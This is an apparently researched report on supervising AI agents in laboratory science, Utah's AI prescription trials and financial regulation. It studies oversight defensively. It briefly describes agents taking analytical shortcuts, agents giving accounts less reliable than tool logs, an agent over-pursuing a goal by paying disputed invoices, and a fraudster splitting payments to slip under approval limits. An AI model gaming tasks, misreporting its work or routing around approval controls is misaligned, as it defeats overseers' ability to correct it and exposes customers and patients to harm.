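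The study did not test these measures. Viewing the steps behind a result would probably have helped with the single fly, but less with the frame shift, where each step looks reasonable. Giving reviewers more time would reduce the time saved by using an agent, and Passi and Singh don't estimate how much would remain.

### Could automated checks take over?

Passi and Singh write that human oversight "will always be necessary" because failure is a normal part of how agents work. They argue that better agents will fail less often but never stop failing entirely. They add that reliable agents can be harder to supervise because people become complacent.

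Even if agents will always make some mistakes, it doesn't follow that a person has to catch them. Software might catch more of them at a lower cost, and human complacency is a reason to use it.

Automated checks could have found several of the errors described above. A team could expose the single-fly shortcut by running the agent's code on invented data in which one fly moves much faster than the rest. It could expose the frame shift by inserting a leg movement at a known frame and checking where the label appears. Horstmann and colleagues gave agents a small part of their data, such as 3 of 44 videos, and then ran the agents' code on the full set. A second agent could read a long trace in seconds and check whether the first one had calculated an average for each fly.

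Some benchmarks already assess more than the final answer. *LifeSciBench*, a set of life-science tasks, uses expert-written grading rules to judge whether a model's reasoning is valid. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, in which agents must commit to a plan before they try to replicate a study. Replication has become quick. Stanford (2026) describes a researcher who, using AI, took 45 minutes to replicate his own 2020 paper on voting by mail. A laboratory could have several agents analyse the same data and ask a scientist to check only the results on which they disagree, although agents built on the same model might take the same shortcut.

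Horstmann and colleagues' results suggest that automation works best when agents have labelled examples and a numerical measure of error. Agents had both when they located 21 points on each fly's body. Every trial with more than one attempt improved from first to last, and several submissions matched or beat the scientists' solution. When agents had to track whole flies without labelled examples or a measure of success, none passed. In four of eight trials with repeated attempts, the agent submitted something worse than its first version. Agents looked at images of their own results and missed errors that a person would have noticed, such as markers placed beside the flies instead of on them. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may well do better.

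A high score can also be misleading. In Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026), a researcher who trains models to predict fly behaviour warns that a model can get "99 percent of the signal right" by repeating what the fly has just done. Someone has to notice that such a score provides no useful information about the animal. Anthropic also reports that the infrastructure for retrieving and validating data in computational biology is often brittle, whereas software development offers agents more structured workflows and reliable interfaces.

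The flawed references are the strongest evidence for keeping people involved, because the automated check was wrong and would have kept rejecting correct work. A better agent might find the flipped coordinates or the bug in the angle code. But scientists also decide what is worth measuring and how much error is acceptable for a given conclusion, and they have to defend those choices to other scientists. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for the standards, but not to make them read every trace.

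The laboratory evidence therefore does not support a claim as strong as "always". In an OpenAI case study on a genomics library, Brent Pedersen says that going far in science still requires expert guidance "for now". In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. A scientist with ten analyses to review in a morning will not read every trace in full. Automated checks could pick out the one or two analyses that need a closer look, provided the scientist still does enough analysis by hand to recognise a bad method.

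## AI prescribing in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI agent could renew patients' prescriptions, and in October a second company's agent began issuing new ones for acne. In both trials, physicians must at first approve each prescription. If the results are good enough, the agent then sends prescriptions directly to pharmacies, and physicians review all of them afterwards, then later only a sample. Reviewing afterwards offers less protection here than in biology, where a researcher can discard a bad analysis, because a patient may already have taken the drug. It therefore matters a great deal when the state lets physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, and what evidence it bases that decision on.

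### The legal route

In Utah, only doctors and certain other licensed clinicians may normally prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree to set such a rule aside for one company and one product. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how this "regulatory mitigation" works. The agency that regulates the profession, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign the agreement. The agreement lasts up to 12 months unless the Office extends it, and the Office can end it at any time. The state uses the agreement to learn whether the rule should change and does not endorse the product.

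Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not let AI programs handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the acne system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before launch.

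### What Doctronic's agent may renew

Doctronic offers an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians. Its terms with the state are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The attached list has 192 drugs, including metformin for diabetes, atorvastatin for cholesterol, sertraline for depression and several contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines.

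The patient must live in Utah and already have a prescription from a licensed clinician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the trial accepts only patients on stable treatment for chronic conditions. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

A renewal costs $4. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks that the name matches, reads the drug and dose, and searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent recommends the renewal. Pharmacists can see that the prescription came from an AI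 system.

### When a physician takes over

The agent must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, other information conflicts, the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold, or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. A patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a physician.

As with refunds, the least dependable trigger is the one that relies on the agent's own judgement, here about how complex a case is. A patient who doesn't mention dizziness, or doesn't connect it with a blood-pressure pill, may not set off any trigger.

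The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that companies must treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working, and that its agreements ensure a company "gains nothing by escalating less". This principle is right but hard to achieve, because physicians cost money and a company that charges $4 for a renewal has an obvious reason to use fewer of them.

### Three phases of review

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

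The signed agreement put the first 250 patients in phase one and listed what the company must measure: how many requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The agreement sets no required minimum or maximum for any of these measures. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before phase two but gives no number, and the Office must approve the move.

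Accounts of the 250 threshold differ, partly because the state changed it. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each drug class, although the signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. According to the Office's FAQ, the trial used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after reaching 250 of its own.

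The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, 250 renewals, mostly for common blood-pressure pills, could have ended prior approval for blood thinners even if physicians had checked very few blood thinner renewals. If the groups in the new rule are the drug list's nine classes, physicians will have to check at least 2,250 renewals, or 250 per class, before the whole list leaves phase one.

The trial was still in phase one about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The trial's 12-month term ran until October 2026. According to the Office's FAQ, the Office has to decide whether the trial continues. The FAQ doesn't mention an extension or any medication group that has reached phase two.

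### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

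| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually thought the renewal was fine. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 of the 65 cases without approval from either. Utah officials say in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other.

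These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The Office has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent missed that a patient's kidneys were getting worse, the physician might not have known either, and the case would count as an agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found ways someone might manipulate the system, though hard limits prevented it from dispensing controlled substances. The Office did not yet have solid evidence that patients benefited.

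The 87 overcautious escalations take up patients' and physicians' time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Loosening the threshold would probably also turn some of the 193 appropriate escalations into renewals. The Office says it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious, which seems wise while physicians still check every renewal and can measure the effect of a change.

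### What happens to the 65 when approval ends

In phase one, the 65 patients mainly face a delay, for example while the physician asks for a blood test before deciding. In phase two, a physician would still read each of those 65 renewals, but only after it had gone to the pharmacy, and the patient might already have collected a 90-day supply.

In phase three, a random 10% sample would include six or seven of the 65, and a 5% sample would include about three. The sample would include one or two of the 22 renewals that neither physician approved. A pharmacist would still see the others, but would have less information than a physician who reads the agent's full interview.

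This does not mean that 65 patients were injured. Most people who go another month without a blood test come to no harm, and suddenly stopping a heart drug can be more dangerous than continuing it. Physicians would presumably also question some renewals from ordinary clinics, where the Office points out that a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. In a fair comparison, the same reviewers would assess renewals from the agent and from clinics without knowing which were which.

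The 65 do show what prior approval currently contributes. If many of them lack the same item, such as a recent kidney test, Doctronic could require that test before the agent renews the drug, which would leave physicians less to catch in phase two. If the missing items vary from patient to patient, no simple rule will replace the physician, and the state has a good reason to keep the group in phase one longer.

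### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

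The Utah Department of Commerce refused the request the next day, saying that practising physicians had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. It described the Board's role as advisory and complained that the letter, which 11 of the 14 members had signed, should have come out of a public meeting. It invited the Board to examine the trial's data and help assess future proposals.

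The state's reply is sound for phase one. While physicians approve every renewal, suspension would have protected few patients and stopped the collection of evidence. But the reply relied on that approval, which the state's plan would remove in phases two and three. The Board's argument that every refill needs a clinical assessment applies mainly to those phases, because the agent would then do the assessment alone.

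The complaint about consultation is harder to dismiss. Under the agreement, Doctronic's performance results were supposed to go to the state medical board, but its members heard nothing before the launch. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the Board to press for strong safeguards. The Office and the Board have since formed a working group, and officials have asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

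### Access to health records

Critics also objected that the agent could renew a drug without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient has received. A full record may also contain blood tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, and a hospital note that a doctor stopped the drug.

In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the record or, failing that, hold a free telehealth appointment; require Doctronic to encourage patients to provide the record or attend an appointment; or change nothing. The Office recommended the second option, under which patients may decline, but Doctronic must ask why and document the answer.

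The Office gave several reasons. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they are among the people the trial could help most. Telehealth companies often renew drugs without earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office also argued that the drug list excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most.

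That last argument is weak. The same memorandum gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent laboratory results matter, and notes that a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder is relevant to patients taking common antidepressants. Doctronic's list includes all these kinds of drug. The Office concedes that long-term records are most useful in chronic disease, which the trial treats. An emergency refill is also a smaller step than a series of 90-day renewals.

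The argument about access is better, but it does not clearly favour encouragement over a requirement. Patients without a record could have taken the free telehealth appointment, so a requirement would mainly have excluded those who could not or would not provide a record or take the appointment.

The Office proposed firmer rules for the riskier drugs. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter. Software can enforce such rules by blocking a refill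 when a visit or review is overdue or a laboratory result is missing.

### Nolla's acne trial

Nolla Health's trial began on 5 October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's agent, Nolla's diagnoses patients and starts treatment. The patient scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history, then the agent scores the acne and chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the agent can choose from eight drugs, all applied to the skin. The app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

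The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most mistakes should be minor and reversible. The agent is not allowed to prescribe pills or to treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A wrong diagnosis could still delay treatment for another skin condition, but patients can reach a physician for free at any hour.

Nolla learned from the Doctronic dispute and met the Medical Licensing Board before receiving approval. A physician the Board chose will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards for humans.

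Oversight again loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and the Office's FAQ requires two independent physicians to do so. The agent then prescribes on its own, and physicians review its decisions weekly until the trial reaches 500 patients. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. The monthly schedule comes from the state's published rule, though some press accounts describe a weekly sample.

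To leave the first stage, Nolla must show that physicians agree with the agent at least 95% of the time and that the agent has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. This is an improvement on the Doctronic agreement, which has no pass mark. Doctronic would fail this standard with its 91% agreement rate but pass with its 97% rate, which counts approval by either physician. A numerical target therefore helps only if the state also defines agreement in advance.

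After a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This safeguard matters more than the exact size of the final sample, if patients report harm and someone connects it with the drug.

### What 100 patients can show

If the true rate of serious harm were 3%, the chance that none of Nolla's first 100 patients suffered serious harm would be about 5% (0.97^100). If the true rate were 1%, the chance would be about 37%.

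The general rule comes from asking which rate p would give a 5% chance of no events among n patients:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is roughly p = 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". With no events in 100 patients, the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. With none in 250, the limit is 1.2%, and with none in 500 it is 0.6%. If 10,000 people later used the app, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 cases of serious harm. Acne creams are probably far safer than that, judging by what doctors already know about the drugs, but results from the first 100 patients could not show it.

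The calculation assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that someone notices any harm. It also assumes that the trial tests the agent alone, but in the first stage physicians stop the prescriptions they consider dangerous. A clean record from that stage therefore shows that the agent and the physicians are safe together. The evidence about the agent alone comes from how often the physicians disagree with it and how serious those disagreements are.

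Agreement rates measured in small samples are also uncertain. If physicians would agree with an agent 90% of the time in the long run, there is still about a 6% chance that they would agree with it in at least 95 of 100 independent cases. If the true rate is exactly 95%, there is about a 38% chance that they would agree in fewer than 95. The Office asks for results from "hundreds of cases", which 100 patients can supply only if many of them receive more than one prescription.

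The monthly sample in the final stage is more likely to catch repeated errors than isolated ones. With a 10% sample, a single bad prescription has a 90% chance of not being reviewed. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times in a month, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 12%. The physician also has to recognise the mistake in a sampled case.

### Whose name is on the prescription

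Every prescription in both trials carries a licensed physician's name, even when no physician has seen it. Each company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside money to insure itself. Doctronic has a policy that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Patients keep their right to sue.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, finds Utah's contract with Doctronic unclear about who is accountable if the agent's errors injure a patient. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract.

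Doctronic's terms of service supported her concern. They disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for harm from renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The Office now says in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

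The named physician's position is less clear. The FAQ says that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched", but under the Doctronic agreement, the Division will not discipline a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to someone whose name will appear in phase three on hundreds of renewals they have never read, and who could otherwise become a moral crumple zone, but it does not protect them from a lawsuit.

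The exemption also weakens one of the reasons for involving a licensed professional. A physician who might lose their licence over bad renewals has a strong incentive to demand better checks. If the state removes that risk, the incentive has to come from the company's insurance, its legal liability and the Office's power to end the trial. That could work well, because the company can change the agent. In that case, though, having a physician's name on the prescription adds little to safety.

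### Gradual expansion

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Doctronic agreement leaves room for this. The Office's director can amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the Division. Doctronic also promises to keep improving the system using clinical outcomes, and the agreement does not require an updated version to repeat phase one. The 250 renewals that physicians checked might therefore come from a version no longer in use.

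Both companies want to expand their AI prescribing. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes weight-loss injections. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company is exploring birth control and that he would like to treat patients as young as 13.

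So far, though, the state has mostly tightened the Doctronic trial. It removed two drugs, required each medication group to qualify separately and arranged for outsiders to check the reported data. It also put Mello on its healthcare AI advisory group. A useful next step would be to require physicians to review a new batch of cases before each substantial update takes effect. Most of these reviews wouldn't have to be slow, because Doctronic could run the new version on requests physicians have already judged.

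### Autonomy in clinical work

Utah is trying AI prescribing, which was almost unknown in American medicine a year earlier. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that clinical AI systems still needed continuous human oversight, although vendors advertised them as autonomous. One described the current systems as "0% autonomous". Interviewees saw the most promise in paperwork, such as clinical notes and billing, where errors do less damage.

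The study is small and its interviews predate both launches, but Doctronic's first months fit the pattern. A physician was approving every prescription its AI renewed, although news reports in January said the AI renewed them without one. Nolla's trial will depart from the pattern if its agent passes the first stage. By October 2026, the agent was handling every step from diagnosis to prescription, with physicians' approval, although one interviewee in the study had doubted that anyone would ever want an agent to do this.

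Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that developers tend to call their systems mere tools, deployers cite the vendor's promises, and clinicians remain liable whether or not they follow the advice. They describe a "double bind" in American malpractice law, where a physician can be blamed for following a harmful recommendation or ignoring a helpful one. In Utah, Doctronic is both developer and deployer, so it has fewer parties to shift responsibility to. A hospital that bought the same agent from a vendor would have to settle by contract who pays for an injury, who can change the agent and who reviews its prescriptions.

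## Approval rules for agents in banks and insurers

Utah's physicians can approve every prescription while the trials are small, but a bank whose agent makes thousands of payments a day would need a large department to approve each one. The bank therefore has to choose which payments need a person's approval. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued non-binding advice that banks, insurers and other financial firms should set clear conditions for when an agent must ask for approval. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has written no special rules for agents, but it can penalise senior managers personally if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their part of a firm.

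### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers a "menu" of 12 practices. Four concern a firm's overall management of AI, including how much risk the board will accept. Six concern individual uses, from choosing a model to supervising it, and two cover cyber security and outside suppliers. A small insurer with a simple chatbot can apply fewer of them than a large bank. The FSB published the draft on 10 June, invited comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October.

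The tenth practice is to match human oversight to the "materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity, and explainability" of each use. Materiality is how much the use matters to the firm. Under the draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to Passi and Singh's four conditions, and the FSB suggests measuring reviewers' performance by the quality of their decisions.

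The draft gives health insurance claims as an example of work where a person might approve every decision because accuracy matters more than speed. A chatbot can answer routine questions alone and alert staff when a customer sounds frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, the FSB describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much the agent may do and sets its limits without approving each action. Firms may also want a "kill switch", which can shut an agent down completely or return its work to people in stages.

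The FSB's final text is stricter about agents than the draft. The FSB changed it because of comments on the draft, growing interest among firms and the distinct risks of agents, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The draft had suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task. The final version calls for clear triggers based on risk and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. Firms should specify the conditions that set off a request for approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

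As with refunds, specific conditions are easier to enforce. Payment software can check whether a payment exceeds £10,000 or goes to an account the bank has never paid before, but a rule about "unusual" payments leaves the agent to decide what is unusual.

### What an approval limit costs and catches

For agents that move money, the June draft suggests human approval or "dual authorisation", in which two people must agree, for transactions above a certain value. Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 5% of them exceed a £10,000 limit. If each review takes three minutes, the daily work is

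10,000 × 0.05 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

Four employees could review the 500 large payments if each spent just over six hours a day on reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would take 500 hours and about 80 employees. Dual authorisation of the large payments would take 50 hours, so the bank might reserve it for the very largest. If 50 payments exceed £100,000, a second approval for those would add two and a half hours.

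The limit puts most of the money under review, but far fewer of the mistakes. If the 500 large payments average £40,000 and the other 9,500 average £500, reviewers see £20 million of the day's £24.75 million, or about 81%. If the agent gets ten payments a day wrong, and large payments are no more error-prone than small ones, reviewers will see one mistake every two days on average, while 19 others go through unreviewed. A misdirected £500 payment matters little to the bank but may be a customer's rent.

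A limit on payouts can stop an insurer's agent from wrongly paying large claims, but not from wrongly refusing claims, because a refusal involves no payout. To protect customers, the insurer would also have to send some refusals to a person for review or make refusals easy to appeal. The FSB lists appeals as a form of oversight and uses refused loans as its example.

### How small payments get around the limit

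A limit on each payment does not restrict how many payments the agent makes. Suppose a fraudster uses forged invoices to trick the agent into sending 200 payments of £9,900 to the same account. The bank loses £1.98 million without any review. This is the composition problem that Zhu and Cai describe, on a larger scale than a shop's refunds. In the worst case, 9,500 payments of £10,000 would total £95 million.

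The bank can close this gap by capping the total that the agent may pay each day without approval. The small payments normally come to £4.75 million a day, so the bank might set the cap at £6 million. The payment system adds each small payment to the day's running total before releasing it, and holds the payment for a person to approve if the new total exceeds £6 million. The cap reduces the most that the agent can pay without approval from £95 million to £6 million, however it divides the money up.

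But £6 million is still a lot to lose. If the fraud happens early in the morning, all £1.98 million will go out while the total is low, and the cap will then hold about £730,000 of legitimate payments in the afternoon. A second cap of £20,000 a day for each recipient would stop the fraud after two payments. The fraudster could then use 100 accounts, so the bank might also limit the total going to accounts it has never paid before, perhaps to £100,000.

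These totals have to include every agent the bank runs, or a second agent could continue where the first one stopped. They should also cover the previous 24 hours, because if they reset at midnight, an agent could spend two days' allowance within minutes. Tighter caps hold up more legitimate payments, especially on busy days such as the end of the month. Staff will then want to raise the caps, which also needs approval.

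### Access to payment systems and records of each step

The FSB draft recommends least privilege for agents. For payments, it suggests a stricter option: the agent has no direct access to the payment system, and a person carries out the transaction. In the example, the agent would prepare a file of 9,500 small payments and an employee would release it with one click. The employee would not be reviewing each payment, but could still compare the number of payments and their total with the previous day's, and might notice that the total had risen from £4.75 million to £6.7 million.

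Firms should also give each agent its own identifier, so that records show which agent acted. The draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. This last detail could reveal that an agent treated "invoice marked as paid" as success even though the money had gone to the wrong account.

A log of the tools and data an agent uses is more reliable than the agent's own account, as Lemkin's experience with Replit showed. If the log shows that an agent assigned to pay suppliers has been opening customers' personal records, the bank can tell that something is wrong without the agent's explanation. The FSB draft tells firms to look for this kind of "scope creep".

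### Reviewers who approve everything

The draft also asks firms to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls "rubber-stamping". Constant overruling also deserves attention, since it may mean the agent is working towards the wrong goal. Firms can use the record of these decisions to improve the agent and the review process.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many payments are wrong. In the example, each of the four reviewers handles 125 payments a day, or 2,500 in a month of 20 working days. If 1% of those payments are wrong, a reviewer should see about 25 bad ones, and a month without a refusal is strong evidence of careless checking. If only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, there is a 78% chance (0.9999^2,500) that a reviewer sees no bad payments all month, in which case a perfect reviewer and a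 careless one would both approve everything.

Review times help show whether reviewers are checking payments. If a review that used to take three minutes now takes ten seconds, the reviewer probably isn't comparing the payment with the invoice. A bank could also plant a few test payments with known errors and count how many the reviewers stop, provided the payment system can never send them. As agents improve and real errors become rare, these tests become more useful than approval rates.

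### Agents as "synthetic employees"

The June draft advised firms that increasingly use agents to adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this advice from the final text and instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This new wording is the best evidence of why the FSB dropped the analogy.

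Banks have long delegated work to people they can't watch all day. A new payments clerk gets a login, a job description, a spending limit and a manager. One clerk enters a large payment and another releases it, and the bank cancels a clerk's access when the clerk leaves. All these controls also suit agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that whoever does the work will pursue different aims from whoever delegated it.

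A bank's control over its employees relies partly on their common sense and motives. If a manager tells a clerk to clear the backlog of unpaid invoices by Friday, the clerk knows this does not mean paying the disputed ones. An agent may aim only to shrink the backlog and pay them all. A clerk who has doubts can ask a colleague, and one tempted to cheat may worry about losing the job, but the bank can't count on an agent to do either.

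Agents can also change much faster than people. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning in the final text that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An annual appraisal would be of little use for judging an agent that got access to a new database yesterday. Unlike a thousand clerks, who will make different mistakes, a thousand copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at the same moment.

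Even the June draft recognised part of this problem. It recommended "dynamic" controls for agents, which grant and withdraw permissions in real time according to the circumstances, because access controls designed for human users have limitations. The FSB was right to drop the employee label, since firms can keep the useful controls without it. A payment limit works the same way whether a clerk or an agent enters the payment. A good track record or a clear job description is a weaker safeguard for an agent than for a person, and calling agents employees would encourage managers to rely on these weaker safeguards.

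### The Mills Review's levels of autonomy

The FCA launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030, and published it in July. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes its "autonomy spectrum", on which people gradually stop doing tasks themselves and instead set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. It has five roles, beginning with operator, collaborator and consultant. Those three names appear in the same order on a scale that Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed in 2025, which ends with approver and observer. On that pattern, a customer with savings to move might use an agent in these ways:

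| Role | How the savings move |
|---|---|
| Operator | The customer uses AI as a tool to look up interest rates, then moves the money |
| Collaborator | The customer and the agent plan the move together and share the work |
| Consultant | The agent compares accounts and recommends one, and the customer decides |
| Approver | The agent arranges the move and asks the customer to agree before money leaves |
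| Observer | The agent moves money whenever it finds a better rate, and the customer can stop it |

One agent can operate at several levels. At the bank, humans approve the payment agent's 500 large payments and at most observe the other 9,500. Calling the whole agent "subject to approval" would misdescribe 95% of its payments, so it makes more sense to assign a level to each type of action.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a future in which consumers mainly delegate to AI instead of getting help from it. Most financial firms have not gone that far in their own work. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The questions about agents were in the full survey, which 105 firms completed.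 Legal 500 reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% of respondents had, or planned to have, agents for approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. Most of these firms therefore neither have nor plan anything like the invented payment agent. The results cover only the firms that took part and may not hold for the whole sector. They also give small and large firms equal weight, although the ten largest users accounted for 62% of the AI systems that respondents rated as highly material. If one of those ten gave its agents more autonomy, the percentage of firms would hardly change, but the decision might affect many more customers.

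### What the Financial Conduct Authority found

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice under the title *AI in financial services* (2026). They come from its supervision of firms, its testing programmes and its contacts with industry. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), there are 20 short case studies, and they create no new requirements. As a collection of examples, they can't show how common each problem is.

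Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that when risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. Adding these rules later left gaps in accountability. In the payment example, a reviewer who notices that dozens of suppliers have new bank details needs to know who can stop the agent. If nobody has decided that in advance, the payments will probably continue while the reviewer looks for someone with the authority to stop them.

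The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms failed to adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. Among the better examples, one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, and another firm's chatbot used a regularly updated list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable and need a human adviser. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA warned against relying too heavily on language models to recognise such signs without testing and safeguards.

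Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the findings in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If an agent tries to send £40,000 to a fraudster and the approval limit stops the payment, no customer loses money or complains, so other banks would not normally hear of it. A report would let the FCA warn them before the same trick works on an agent with a higher limit.

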